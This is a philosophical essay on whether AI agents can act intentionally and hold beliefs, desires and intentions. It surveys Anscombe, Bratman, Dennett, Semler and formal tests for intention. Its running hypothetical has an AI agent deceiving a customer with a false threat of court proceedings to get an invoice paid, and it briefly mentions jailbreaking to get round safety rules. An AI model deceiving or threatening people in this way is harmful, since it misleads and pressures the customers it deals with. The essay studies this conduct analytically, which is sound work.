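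An agent also doesn't have to be able to answer the question aloud. Anscombe thinks animals have intentions, because we naturally describe a cat stalking a bird in terms of what it is trying to do. She also denies that people can settle what they intended just by saying so. If the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, we can still doubt him. We should doubt a language model's answers at least as much, even when they are fluent.

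### Bratman on plans

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case and explained other uses of "intention" in terms of it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) begins instead with intentions for the future. He says that human beings are planning creatures who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and that this lets them coordinate their actions over time and with other people.

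Bratman argues that an intention is more than a desire combined with a belief. I can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if I know that I cannot do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if my beliefs are true. Intentions also tend to persist: someone who has decided to go to the library this afternoon does not keep reopening the question, but starts working out how to get there. Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

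Bratman rejects what he calls the Simple View, on which doing something intentionally means carrying out an intention to do it. In his example, a skilled player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile at a target in each, one with each hand. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each is hard to hit and he improves his chances by trying for both. He hits the first target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If the Simple View were right, he must have intended to hit it, and since he was trying equally hard to hit the second target, he must have intended to hit that one as well. He would then have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, which is irrational, yet he is not playing irrationally. Bratman concludes that the player intended something, perhaps to try for each target, but did not intend to hit the first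 one.

So the AI agent may have deceived the customer intentionally even if an investigator finds no plan to do so. It is also implausible that wrongdoing requires planning, since Suzie needed no plan to punch her classmate. If a system makes plans, keeps them consistent and sticks to them, that is good evidence that it can act intentionally, but a being that only ever acted on the spur of the moment might still act wrongly.

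### Aim, means and side effect

When a clerk sends the debt letter, she aims to get the invoice paid by Friday. Her means is the customer's false belief that court proceedings have begun. The letter may also ruin the customer's weekend, which the clerk can foresee without wanting or needing it.

One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask what would make the clerk change her plan. Anscombe points out that you cannot do one thing in order to bring about another while believing that it won't. If the clerk learns that the customer's lawyer has checked with the court, she has to rewrite the letter or find another way to get the money, because her plan depended on deceiving the customer. If she learns that the customer is a calm person who will enjoy the weekend anyway, she has no reason to change the plan.

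Anscombe thought that the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it could decide whether a killing is murder. When Oxford proposed to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, she wrote a pamphlet against it, from which the University of Notre Dame prints extracts. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that Truman did this at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On her view, someone who attacks munitions factories as carefully as possible is not a murderer, even if he is certain that some innocent people will die. But she added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" can turn such an attack into murder. Bratman notes that Jeremy Bentham used "intentional" more broadly, calling some consequences "obliquely" rather than directly intentional. Even on Anscombe's narrower view, a foreseen side effect can make an action wrong,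 so a clerk who knows that the customer has a weak heart should think about what the letter may do to him.

### Wrongs that nobody intended

Suppose a second clerk, without looking in the file, writes that proceedings have begun. She is reckless, because she knows that this may be false and does not care. A third clerk has misread the customer's name and sincerely believes that there is a court case. He is negligent, because he should have checked. Neither clerk meant to deceive anyone, but both have treated the customer wrongly.

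These cases are compatible with Davidson's theory, since each clerk intentionally sent a letter that was also a false threat. Forgetting is harder to explain. A babysitter who forgets to give a diabetic child his insulin may not be doing anything at the time that we could describe as intentionally withholding it. Some philosophers would trace her lapse to an earlier choice, such as not setting an alarm, but she may have made no such choice. Taken strictly, Semler's requirement that an action flow from the agent's mental states would mean that the babysitter did nothing wrong.

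The condition is better applied to the babysitter herself than to each thing she does or fails to do. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it, and here the condition requires only having it. A duty to take care is a duty to do things like checking the file or setting an alarm, and only a being that can act intentionally can do them on purpose. This is why the babysitter can be careless but a loose roof tile cannot. Lennie, who kills without meaning to, also meets the condition because he is capable of acting intentionally.

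Looking at one incident alone therefore shows little about whether an AI agent did wrong. An agent that carelessly pays the wrong account could be doing wrong if it has the capacity for intentional action and meets any other conditions for wrongdoing. Without that capacity, none of its mistakes are wrongs, however much damage they do.

### Thinner accounts of agency

Some researchers define agency without requiring beliefs, desires or intentions in Davidson's sense. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or way of choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. One of its examples is a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%, so the mouse goes right. If the odds were reversed and the mouse learned of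 this, it would go left instead, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with two layers. One contains events, such as where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The other contains the rules behind those events, including the odds of slipping, where the cheese usually is and the mouse's way of deciding. Experimenters change one rule at a time and see which others change in response. If the mouse's way of deciding changes when the cheese's usual place changes, that is a sign that the mouse is an agent pursuing cheese.

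Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on operating it as before. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results shape behaviour, is in general not an agent once training has ended and its policy is fixed. The training process is part of the agent. An AI agent built on a language model may be different, because it can read about a change and respond without retraining. If it learned that the customer ignores threats but pays when offered instalments, and then offered instalments, it would seem to meet the definition.

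This definition is too weak for moral purposes. A program that sets prices and updates its estimate of demand every night would also qualify, even if nothing in it amounted to a belief about a customer. A defender can reply that Kenton and colleagues wanted to find systems that pursue goals, because such systems may be dangerous, and were not trying to say which ones can do wrong. Their definition also captures part of what Davidson meant by "because". If the clerk lied to get paid, she would probably not have lied had she known the lie would not work. But acting for a reason involves more than responding to consequences.

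The method has technical problems too. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that researchers can draw the same causal model with or without the second layer, and that the method finds an agent in only one version. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further, arguing that agency always depends on a frame of reference. That may be acceptable for predicting a system, but it is harder to accept that whether the letter was wrong could depend on the frame someone chose.

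In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin uses the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning to distinguish non-agents from agents. In supervised learning, a system such as a spam filter learns from examples to give the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do well over a whole episode, in which each output affects later inputs. A game-playing system may therefore learn to give up points now to gain more later. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to the consequences of its outputs gives a system goals and so makes it an agent. Butlin presents this as minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and non-agents.

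By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text looks more like the spam filter. Further training might make it an agent, especially if that training rewarded it for completing tasks with many steps. But a program that learns to get through a maze can have a goal in this sense without any idea of what it is doing, and it is hard to see how having such a goal could make it capable of wrongdoing. Butlin replies that some reinforcement learning systems also represent which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and use this to choose what to do. According to Butlin, these systems act on facts that count in favour of their actions, and so act for reasons.

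Dung disagrees in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Dung thinks Butlin describes only a way of controlling behaviour by calculating the value of outcomes, and that reasons must belong to the system as a whole. Otherwise, brain calculations that guide our movements, which we can neither reflect on nor experience, might count as intentional actions. The dispute is over whether a system need only represent a fact that favours an action or must also treat that fact as its own reason.

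Dung proposes measuring agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can score high on some and low on others. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy but are still agents. A robot might pursue goals, plan ahead and need no supervision without acting for any reason of its own. High scores on the four dimensions other than intentionality would therefore not show that a system can act wrongly. Dung could reply that the measure need not settle this, and that anyone who wants a threshold for moral agency can set one for intentionality.

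However, the threshold should not be too high. Dung suggests that a being acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. This may be enough, but Dung leaves open whether it is necessary, and it seems not to be for young children. Suzie, a young child, can intentionally hit a classmate to get a toy back without ever having considered whether that is a good reason. *Agency as a functional kind (2026)* offers an intermediate standard on which an agent must be able to model what would happen if it acted differently. Suzie can probably do this, and so could an artificial system.

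### What an assessor could look for

None of these marks proves on its own that an AI system can act intentionally, and whether the system has the mental states behind them is a separate question. The case is stronger when a system shows more of the marks and shows them across more varied tasks.

- It changes what it does when it learns that its action will not achieve the goal.
- Its information and its goal together produce the action through the system's own choice, and not through a fault or a habit of phrasing.
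- It keeps to a plan, works out the steps that remain, and drops or revises plans that conflict.
- It tries again, or tries something else, when a means fails, but makes no effort to bring about side effects.
- What it says it is doing helps to determine what it does, so that its statements are more than guesses made afterwards.

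## Whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions

The debt letter was a lie only if the AI agent had beliefs and intentions. Semler argues that no existing AI system has beliefs, desires or intentions, because none qualifies under either of two popular theories of mind. Interpretivism holds that a being has mental states if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalism requires internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in reasoning. Semler completed the thesis in January 2025, and its main examples are ChatGPT and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Several of its factual premises need checking against the systems of late 2026.

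### Three strengths of interpretivism

Semler uses Daniel Dennett's interpretivism. Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of nature, as geologists do with volcanoes. We take the design stance when we rely on what a thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it to. We take the intentional stance when we ascribe beliefs and desires to something and expect it to act on them. If Jamie wants to make guacamole and thinks the shop has avocados, we can predict which aisle she will go to.

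Interpretivists say that a being has a mind if the intentional stance suits it, but "suits" can be read more or less strictly. On the loosest reading, it is enough that someone can take the stance towards it. Almost everything would then have a mind, since people who watch a film of moving shapes will say that some circles are chasing a triangle. On the strictest reading, the stance suits a being only if we cannot explain its behaviour otherwise, as some philosophers say is true of companies. Semler thinks this is too strict, because we could in principle explain a person's behaviour by neurons, genes and upbringing. A system that nobody understood would also qualify more easily than one whose engineers could explain it.

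Semler settles on a version between these, close to Dennett's own, on which the intentional stance must be useful. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a rough standard for this, on which a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

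In Semler's view, beliefs and desires fail this test for language models, because saying that the model is predicting the next token is often simpler and more informative. But that description predicts little by itself. If the customer replies to the debt letter that the firm received the money last week, knowing that the AI agent will produce a likely token doesn't help anyone work out whether it will check the bank statement, apologise or repeat the threat. Someone who thinks the agent wants the invoice settled can make a good guess. Semler also warns against denying a capacity merely because a more detailed description is available, a mistake that Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the redescription fallacy. For example, a piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Semler's case therefore depends on finding behaviour that the design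 stance predicts better than attributing beliefs and desires does.

### Stability when the wording changes

The main evidence against ascribing beliefs and desires to language models is that their answers are unstable. Semler argues that ascribing these states would explain nothing if we had to posit a new set for every answer. ChatGPT could assert something and later assert the opposite. Small changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning could change the answer completely, and users could get round the system's safety rules with the right instructions ("jailbreaking"). People contradict themselves too, but most of their beliefs are consistent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, but according to Semler even they see instability as the biggest threat to ascribing mental states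 to these systems.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of instability in 18 models, all released since July 2026. They wrote 136 groups of four simple questions that test the same skill but differ in names, the order of clauses or the details of a picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure, the average for the five best models fell to 85.8%, and scores across all 18 models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

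Sixteen correct answers in a row is a severe standard, since someone who was right 99% of the time, with errors falling at random, would meet it only about 85% of the time. The questions were also ones that some earlier model had got wrong, and individual human testers answered only about 91% of the original versions correctly. Most of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and a person who miscounts the mugs in a picture still has beliefs about them. Defenders of machine belief have more trouble with the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the changed detail. But people do this too, and when asked about a treaty that never existed, three out of four testers named a real one.

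Rewording a simple question seldom changes the best current models' answers, so Semler's premise no longer holds as strongly as originally stated. It holds better for small models. It may also hold for values, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that the value preferences these systems express can depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Long tasks are better evidence about a model's goals than quiz questions are. AI agents now often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. During such a job the model's input keeps changing as files, error messages and search results come in, and the model would not finish if its goal changed each time. Jailbreaking remains a problem for the view that models have stable goals. People also abandon their principles under pressure, though, and we explain that by saying that their beliefs or desires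 changed. The comparison holds when a user persuades the model with arguments, but not when a user happens to find an odd phrasing that works.

### Improbable words and frozen weights

Semler also relies on experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who predicted a model's mistakes from the fact that it learned to predict text. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the method can decode an unusual sentence as easily as a common one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was improbable. The design stance led the researchers to expect this difference, but the assumption that GPT-4 knows how the cipher works would not have.

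van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, report that reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy and how long they reason. This premise therefore survives in a weaker form, but Semler draws too much from it. Optical illusions reveal how human vision works, and we need the design stance to predict them, yet nobody infers that people have no beliefs about what they see. If beliefs and desires explain most of what a system does, we can leave some of its errors to the engineers.

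Another argument is that a genuine agent would need to keep learning after its release, whereas a model's weights, or parameters, are fixed by training. Semler imagines that the chess authorities introduce a new rule in 2025. AlphaZero, trained earlier, would keep breaking the rule however many games it lost as a result, while a human player who heard about the rule would adjust. Semler says language models have the same limitation because they lose whatever they pick up in one session when the next begins.

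This is a good argument about AlphaZero, which can learn only through training, but an AI agent can read the new rule and save it in a file for next time. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such files to a notebook described by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook its owner reliably consults can serve the same function as biological memory. Losing everything at the end of a session does not rule out beliefs either. A person with severe amnesia may forget every conversation within minutes, but they still believe it is raining when they see rain through the window, and they pick up an umbrella. Frozen weights do limit how an agent can change. It can note that one customer is easily upset, but its notes do not retrain the habits it brings to every task.

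### Marion Starlight and the Valentine's party

Some philosophers think that even the older systems showed behaviour that only mental states explain well. In an example from Lederman and Mahowald, ChatGPT had to invent a name for a historical figure and then give facts about that person under the invented name. It chose "Marion Starlight" and gave facts that fitted Robespierre. The system seemed to give the name a meaning of its own, whereas a library only passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the easiest explanation is that the system intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and that this explanation also predicts how it would answer further questions.

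Semler first replies that the name might already have occurred in the training data. This is easy to test with other invented names. Semler's main reply is that a made-up name is the most probable continuation of such a request, and that the model then puts the new name wherever the old one would have gone. But this comes close to describing what it is to use a name for someone. Something in the system has to link the two names and keep them linked through unforeseen questions. Semler argues more convincingly that one clever performance does not justify ascribing mental states to a system when those states explain the rest of its behaviour badly.

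Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider a longer stretch of behaviour from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its inhabitants were AI agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent began with a written backstory that included its goals, and it recorded its observations in a memory file. It used the language model to rate the importance of its memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for each day, which it could revise as things happened. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. An observer who ignored this goal would see only unconnected conversations.

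Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this satisfies both interpretivism and the related view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They allow that Eric Schwitzgebel's theory may be an exception, because it counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief. On that theory, a system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer.

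The reason to think the party planner had desires is that the sentences in its file steered what it did. The programmer's labelling the file "desires" does not show that it contained any. One might object that the desire was not the planner's own, since someone else had written it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a similar argument, that language models depend on external inputs and lack any volition of their own. But a clerk may also want an invoice paid only because her manager told her to get it paid. The more important difference is that she also wants other things, such as to keep her job and to think well of herself, and these can make her refuse. An agent whose only goal came from someone else might still have a desire, but it would have little that could compete with its instructions.

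Semler similarly compares a language model's goal with that of a plant, which grows towards the light without any desire to do so. The comparison suits a network that only predicts text, but it fits the party planner less well, because that agent found out what its guests wanted and changed its plans accordingly.

### Whether a good explanation is evidence of a mind

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) concludes that there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system is an agent because its behaviour can be explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. That an algorithm produces the behaviour does not count against this, since neurons produce human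 behaviour and political scientists still explain votes by what voters want.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a more sceptical survey of the literature, treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. People attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, because of superficial cues. The survey suggests that if newer systems seem to understand for longer, this may only be a stronger illusion.

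Dennett held a stronger view than the one the survey ascribes to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him as saying that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. The survey's worry would still count against List if ascribing beliefs to an AI agent were no better supported than ascribing fear to a triangle. But the film of the triangle ends before anyone can test whether it is afraid, and ELIZA soon disappointed people who expected it to understand them. If ascribing beliefs to an agent keeps predicting what it does in hundreds of new situations, the ascription has better support than in either of those cases.

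Someone who thinks that minds depend on inner workings can accept all this and still want to examine how these systems work internally. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces much of the debate about them to deep disagreements of this kind over language and cognition, which better performance alone will not settle.

### Whether the words are about anything

Representationalists look for internal states that are about things, such as the customer, the court and next Friday. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system could never acquire such states from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander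 writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

A language model is trained on far more text than the octopus sees, including a great deal about bears and sticks, and it can usually offer sensible advice, but the words may still not mean anything to it. Van Duijn and colleagues collect several replies to the argument. One is that many concepts, such as "prime number", get their meaning largely from their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Another is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and a model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to it in the same way.

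Other critics say that a model can only reason about words. Stoljar and Zhang, whom Semler cites, use the example that the best bananas grow in the tropics. They argue that ChatGPT's only evidence for this could be how people use the word "banana", and that no fact about the use of a word entails anything about bananas. But most people in cold countries also learned this from sentences. They took the sentences to be about fruit, and the dispute is over whether a model does the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Their argument does not help Semler, because it assumes what Semler needs to prove.

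Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the most detailed account of how training might connect words to the world. They hold that an internal state refers to something only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing through some causal connection, and its history must make it possible for the state to be wrong. Training text provides the connection, because people wrote it in response to the world. But when a model learns to predict text, "Paris" counts as correct if it was the next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. They argue that later training adds a standard outside the text when it rewards true answers and penalises false ones. Semler accepts that training text provides the connection but doubts that later training provides the standard, because the data that developers use to decide the rewards may not match the truth.

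This doubt has less force when the reward depends on whether something works. If a developer rewards a model for writing code that runs, running the code shows whether the model has succeeded. An AI agent gets similar feedback during its work. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it learns something about its use of the word "delete". They add that such feedback reaches the model mostly as text, that it changes the weights only if developers train on records of these episodes, and that the agent has no body to put at risk.

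The connection is therefore strongest for things the agent can act on and check, such as files and programs, and weaker for things it knows only from reading, such as a ruined weekend. In the debt letter case, the agent at least got its information about legal action by searching the firm's files.

Semler doubts that adding images solves the problem, since a model may process them much as it processes text. The results of Kelly and colleagues partly support this. People did best on the picture questions and worst on those about mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best at mathematics and worst with pictures. But the strongest model still got about 90% of the picture groups right sixteen times in a row, which is hard to explain if its words have no connection to what the pictures show.

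### Maps inside the network

To be a belief, a state must stand for something and also play a part in reasoning. Semler finds little sign of the latter in language models. Some of the positive evidence was thin. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, GPT-4 judged whether objects counted as mops, pencils or whistles much as people do. Semler reasonably objects that judgments about three kinds of household object cannot show that a system has a general understanding of the world.

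Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then worked out where the pieces were by using a probe, a simple program that learns to read information from a network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network therefore used the information that the probe recovered, although the sceptical survey is right that a model may never use what researchers can decode from it.

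Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result with networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did badly on unusual detours, and the street map implied by their predictions contained many impossible streets and flyovers. van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello network trained on random games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play produces a wide range of positions, whereas experts, like taxi drivers, make sensible choices. Models trained on human writing probably end up with partly inconsistent representations of the world, since people write down only what they find worth describing.

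Semler argues that when one study finds a capacity, another often finds the opposite, and that the burden of proof is on those who claim the capacity. But the Othello and Manhattan results are compatible. They suggest that a network can represent one subject coherently and another badly, as people can.

The AI agent would need only a few such states to deceive the customer, including one for the facts and another for what the customer thinks. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in two small language models reading stories about characters with false beliefs. Using probes on the models' internal activity, they could decode the character's belief and the true situation separately, and altering that activity changed the models' answers. But Bortoletto and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the prompt can alter models' representations of other people's beliefs.

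The claim that language models reason poorly about anything new has held up worst. Semler called them "famously bad at arithmetic", but in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof. Kelly and colleagues cite it among recent advances in mathematics. Claude could not have memorised the proof, because no earlier proof existed. The check guarantees that the proof is right but does not show how Claude found it, and in principle a system could try many bad ideas and keep the few that work. Still, each step in a long proof depends on earlier ones, and it is difficult to see how a system could keep producing such steps unless its internal states stood in something like logical relations.

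Another of Semler's examples is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training fails to infer "B is A". According to van Duijn and colleagues, the problem concerns how training stores facts. Models reverse the same facts without difficulty when they appear in the prompt, and an AI agent would get most of its information about a particular customer from the prompt.

Intentions, unlike beliefs, settle what an agent will do. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds used a game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot may play without having settled on an object. A human player thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. The chatbot gives answers that fit many objects, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different one.

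Researchers have seen signs of commitment over short stretches. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets and found that its internal activity represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When they suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the line changed. A system that writes out intermediate steps could also write down an object before the first question and stick to it, provided the software kept the note. The result of the guessing game therefore depends partly on how the system is set up. An AI agent that writes a plan and works through it over several hours more plausibly has intentions than a chatbot that starts afresh with each reply.

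### What would hold the beliefs

If something believes that no court proceedings exist, it is probably not the trained network. The same network can serve thousands of users at once, and it may also run the customer's own AI agent, which has been told to delay payment for as long as possible. It would be strange to say that the network wants the invoice paid by Friday and also wants it left unpaid. The network's weights also don't contain the information about this customer.

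Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of one conversation. He too rejects the abstract model as the thing we talk to, along with the particular machine it runs on. He ascribes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the virtual entity. A system has these if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with beliefs and desires. The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

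*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers in different places may store and process its contents, but the customer deals with one cart that persists from page to page. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and leaving out phenomenology. The mechanics are a sensible place to start when trying to find out which system held a piece of information when it acted.

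Semler had already rejected the suggestion that each session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt alone could turn something that is not an agent into one. But loading the right program turns a computer that cannot play chess into a chess player, and a prompt can change what a language model does almost as much. Semler adds that positing new beliefs for every session makes them less useful for explaining anything. That is fair if the beliefs last for only one reply. But beliefs that guide a day's work on one firm's accounts can explain a good deal, even though a session at another firm would need different ones.

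Another candidate is the character the model plays. Shanahan and his co-authors describe a chatbot as a simulator that is never fully fixed in a single role. At each point many characters would fit the conversation so far, and each new exchange narrows the range. Semler prefers this description to ascribing beliefs to the chatbot. The actor Lupita Nyong'o also behaves very differently from film to film, but her interviews are independent evidence of a person with stable beliefs behind the roles, and we have no such evidence for ChatGPT.

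Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's more radical view that the characters are only projections in the user's mind. Birch argues that several copies of a model may help produce one conversation, so no single thing could be the character. The shopping cart example weakens this argument, since it is one cart however many machines are involved. Role-play also doesn't make what happens any less real. An actor who plays a thief and picks a spectator's pocket has still taken the wallet. If an AI agent playing a ruthless debt collector emails a customer a false threat, the customer has really been sent one. To predict what the debt collector will do next, we would still have to ask what it wants and what it thinks the customer believes.

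In the debt letter case, the best candidate for having beliefs, desires and intentions is the whole agent, meaning the network together with its instructions, memory and tools. This is supported by how the parts work together. The instructions supply the goal, the search supplies the information that there was no legal action, and the network uses both to determine what to do. List makes a similar claim about free will, which he attributes to the whole AI system rather than the computer, just as it belongs to a person rather than a brain. Semler also allows that a particular application of a model is a better candidate for moral agency than the model alone, but doubts that memory or tools help much if the system's behaviour still comes entirely from next-token prediction.

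That doubt is weaker now that such agents can carry out long tasks. On the version of interpretivism that Semler accepts, "it believed there was no court case and wanted the money by Friday" is a serious explanation of the letter, provided the agent would have acted differently if the search had found a case or the invoice had been paid. A representationalist has less evidence, because researchers have studied internal states almost entirely in language models on their own. Van Duijn and colleagues find little such evidence for AI agents at work.

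## How to test whether an AI agent acted intentionally

Whether the AI agent wrote the debt letter because it wanted the money and knew there was no court case depends partly on what it would have done if the facts had been different. We can only guess at this for a clerk, but an experimenter can restore an AI agent's original files and instructions, change one fact, and run it again as often as necessary.

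### Guaranteeing the outcome

The most useful test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still has a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were getting the money anyway. He knew the car would burn but did not intend to destroy it, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

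Working with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already put this idea into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an agent that performed the action a intended to affect the outcome O if

Σₛ Pr(s) · u(a, s) ≤ max Σₛ Pr(s) · u(a′, s; O ← O(a, s))

- s is a situation the agent thinks possible, including what causes what in it, and Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives it.
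- u is utility, a number for how much the agent values a result, so u(a, s) is the value of doing a in situation s.
- Σₛ means adding up over all the situations. The left side is therefore the value the agent expects from what it did.
- a′ is an alternative action, and max picks the best one from a list called the reference set.
- O(a, s) is how O would turn out in s if the agent did a. The arrow means that O turns out this way even though the agent does a′ instead.

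In words, some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent if it had got O for free.

Suppose the AI agent assigns 10 points to payment by Friday and subtracts 1 point for sending a threat, because the customer may complain. It expects an 80% chance of payment after a threat and a 30% chance after a polite reminder. The threat is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points and the reminder 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so the agent sends the threat. If the reminder were just as likely to be followed by payment, it would be worth 8 points and the agent would send it instead, so the agent intended to get paid. The reminder would also be worth 8 points if the customer were going to believe in the threatened court case whatever the agent sent, so the agent intended that belief too, as a means of getting paid. But if something else were going to ruin the customer's weekend, the reminder would still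 be worth only 3 points and the agent would still send the threat, so the ruined weekend was a side effect.

Payment and a ruined weekend together also satisfy the formula, but only because payment does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require that no smaller part of O satisfy it alone. O can still have several members if the agent acts for several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and that none of these benefits alone would make her give. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to get the newsletter that comes with the donation.

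The verdict also depends on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives the action is compared with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. Similarly, if the AI agent could have got the money on Monday by offering instalments, it chose the threat over that offer to get the money sooner. It is reasonable for the verdict to vary in this way, since "why did you do that?" often means "why that and not this?", but an investigator has to say which alternatives they are using.

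An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the particular result that occurs. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended result be the one the agent likes best among those it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that an agent could then intend things it has no influence over. They imagine a video app that is scored on viewing time and does best when a user falls asleep with the app running. The app does nothing to make users fall asleep, so it cannot intend this. Their own definition holds the outcome fixed only in situations where the agent's choice affects it.

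These formulas require the agent's probabilities and utilities, which nobody can read directly from a network's parameters. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and counts it as intended if the system then behaves differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real system fully meets these conditions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how close language models come.

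The behavioural test gives sensible answers in simple cases. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the far right, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept going if the user said "apple" instead.

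### Three variations on the debt letter

An experimenter could run the agent a hundred times on the original case and a hundred times on each of three variants. One run of each would not be enough, because the letter can differ by chance. The results in this table are imaginary.

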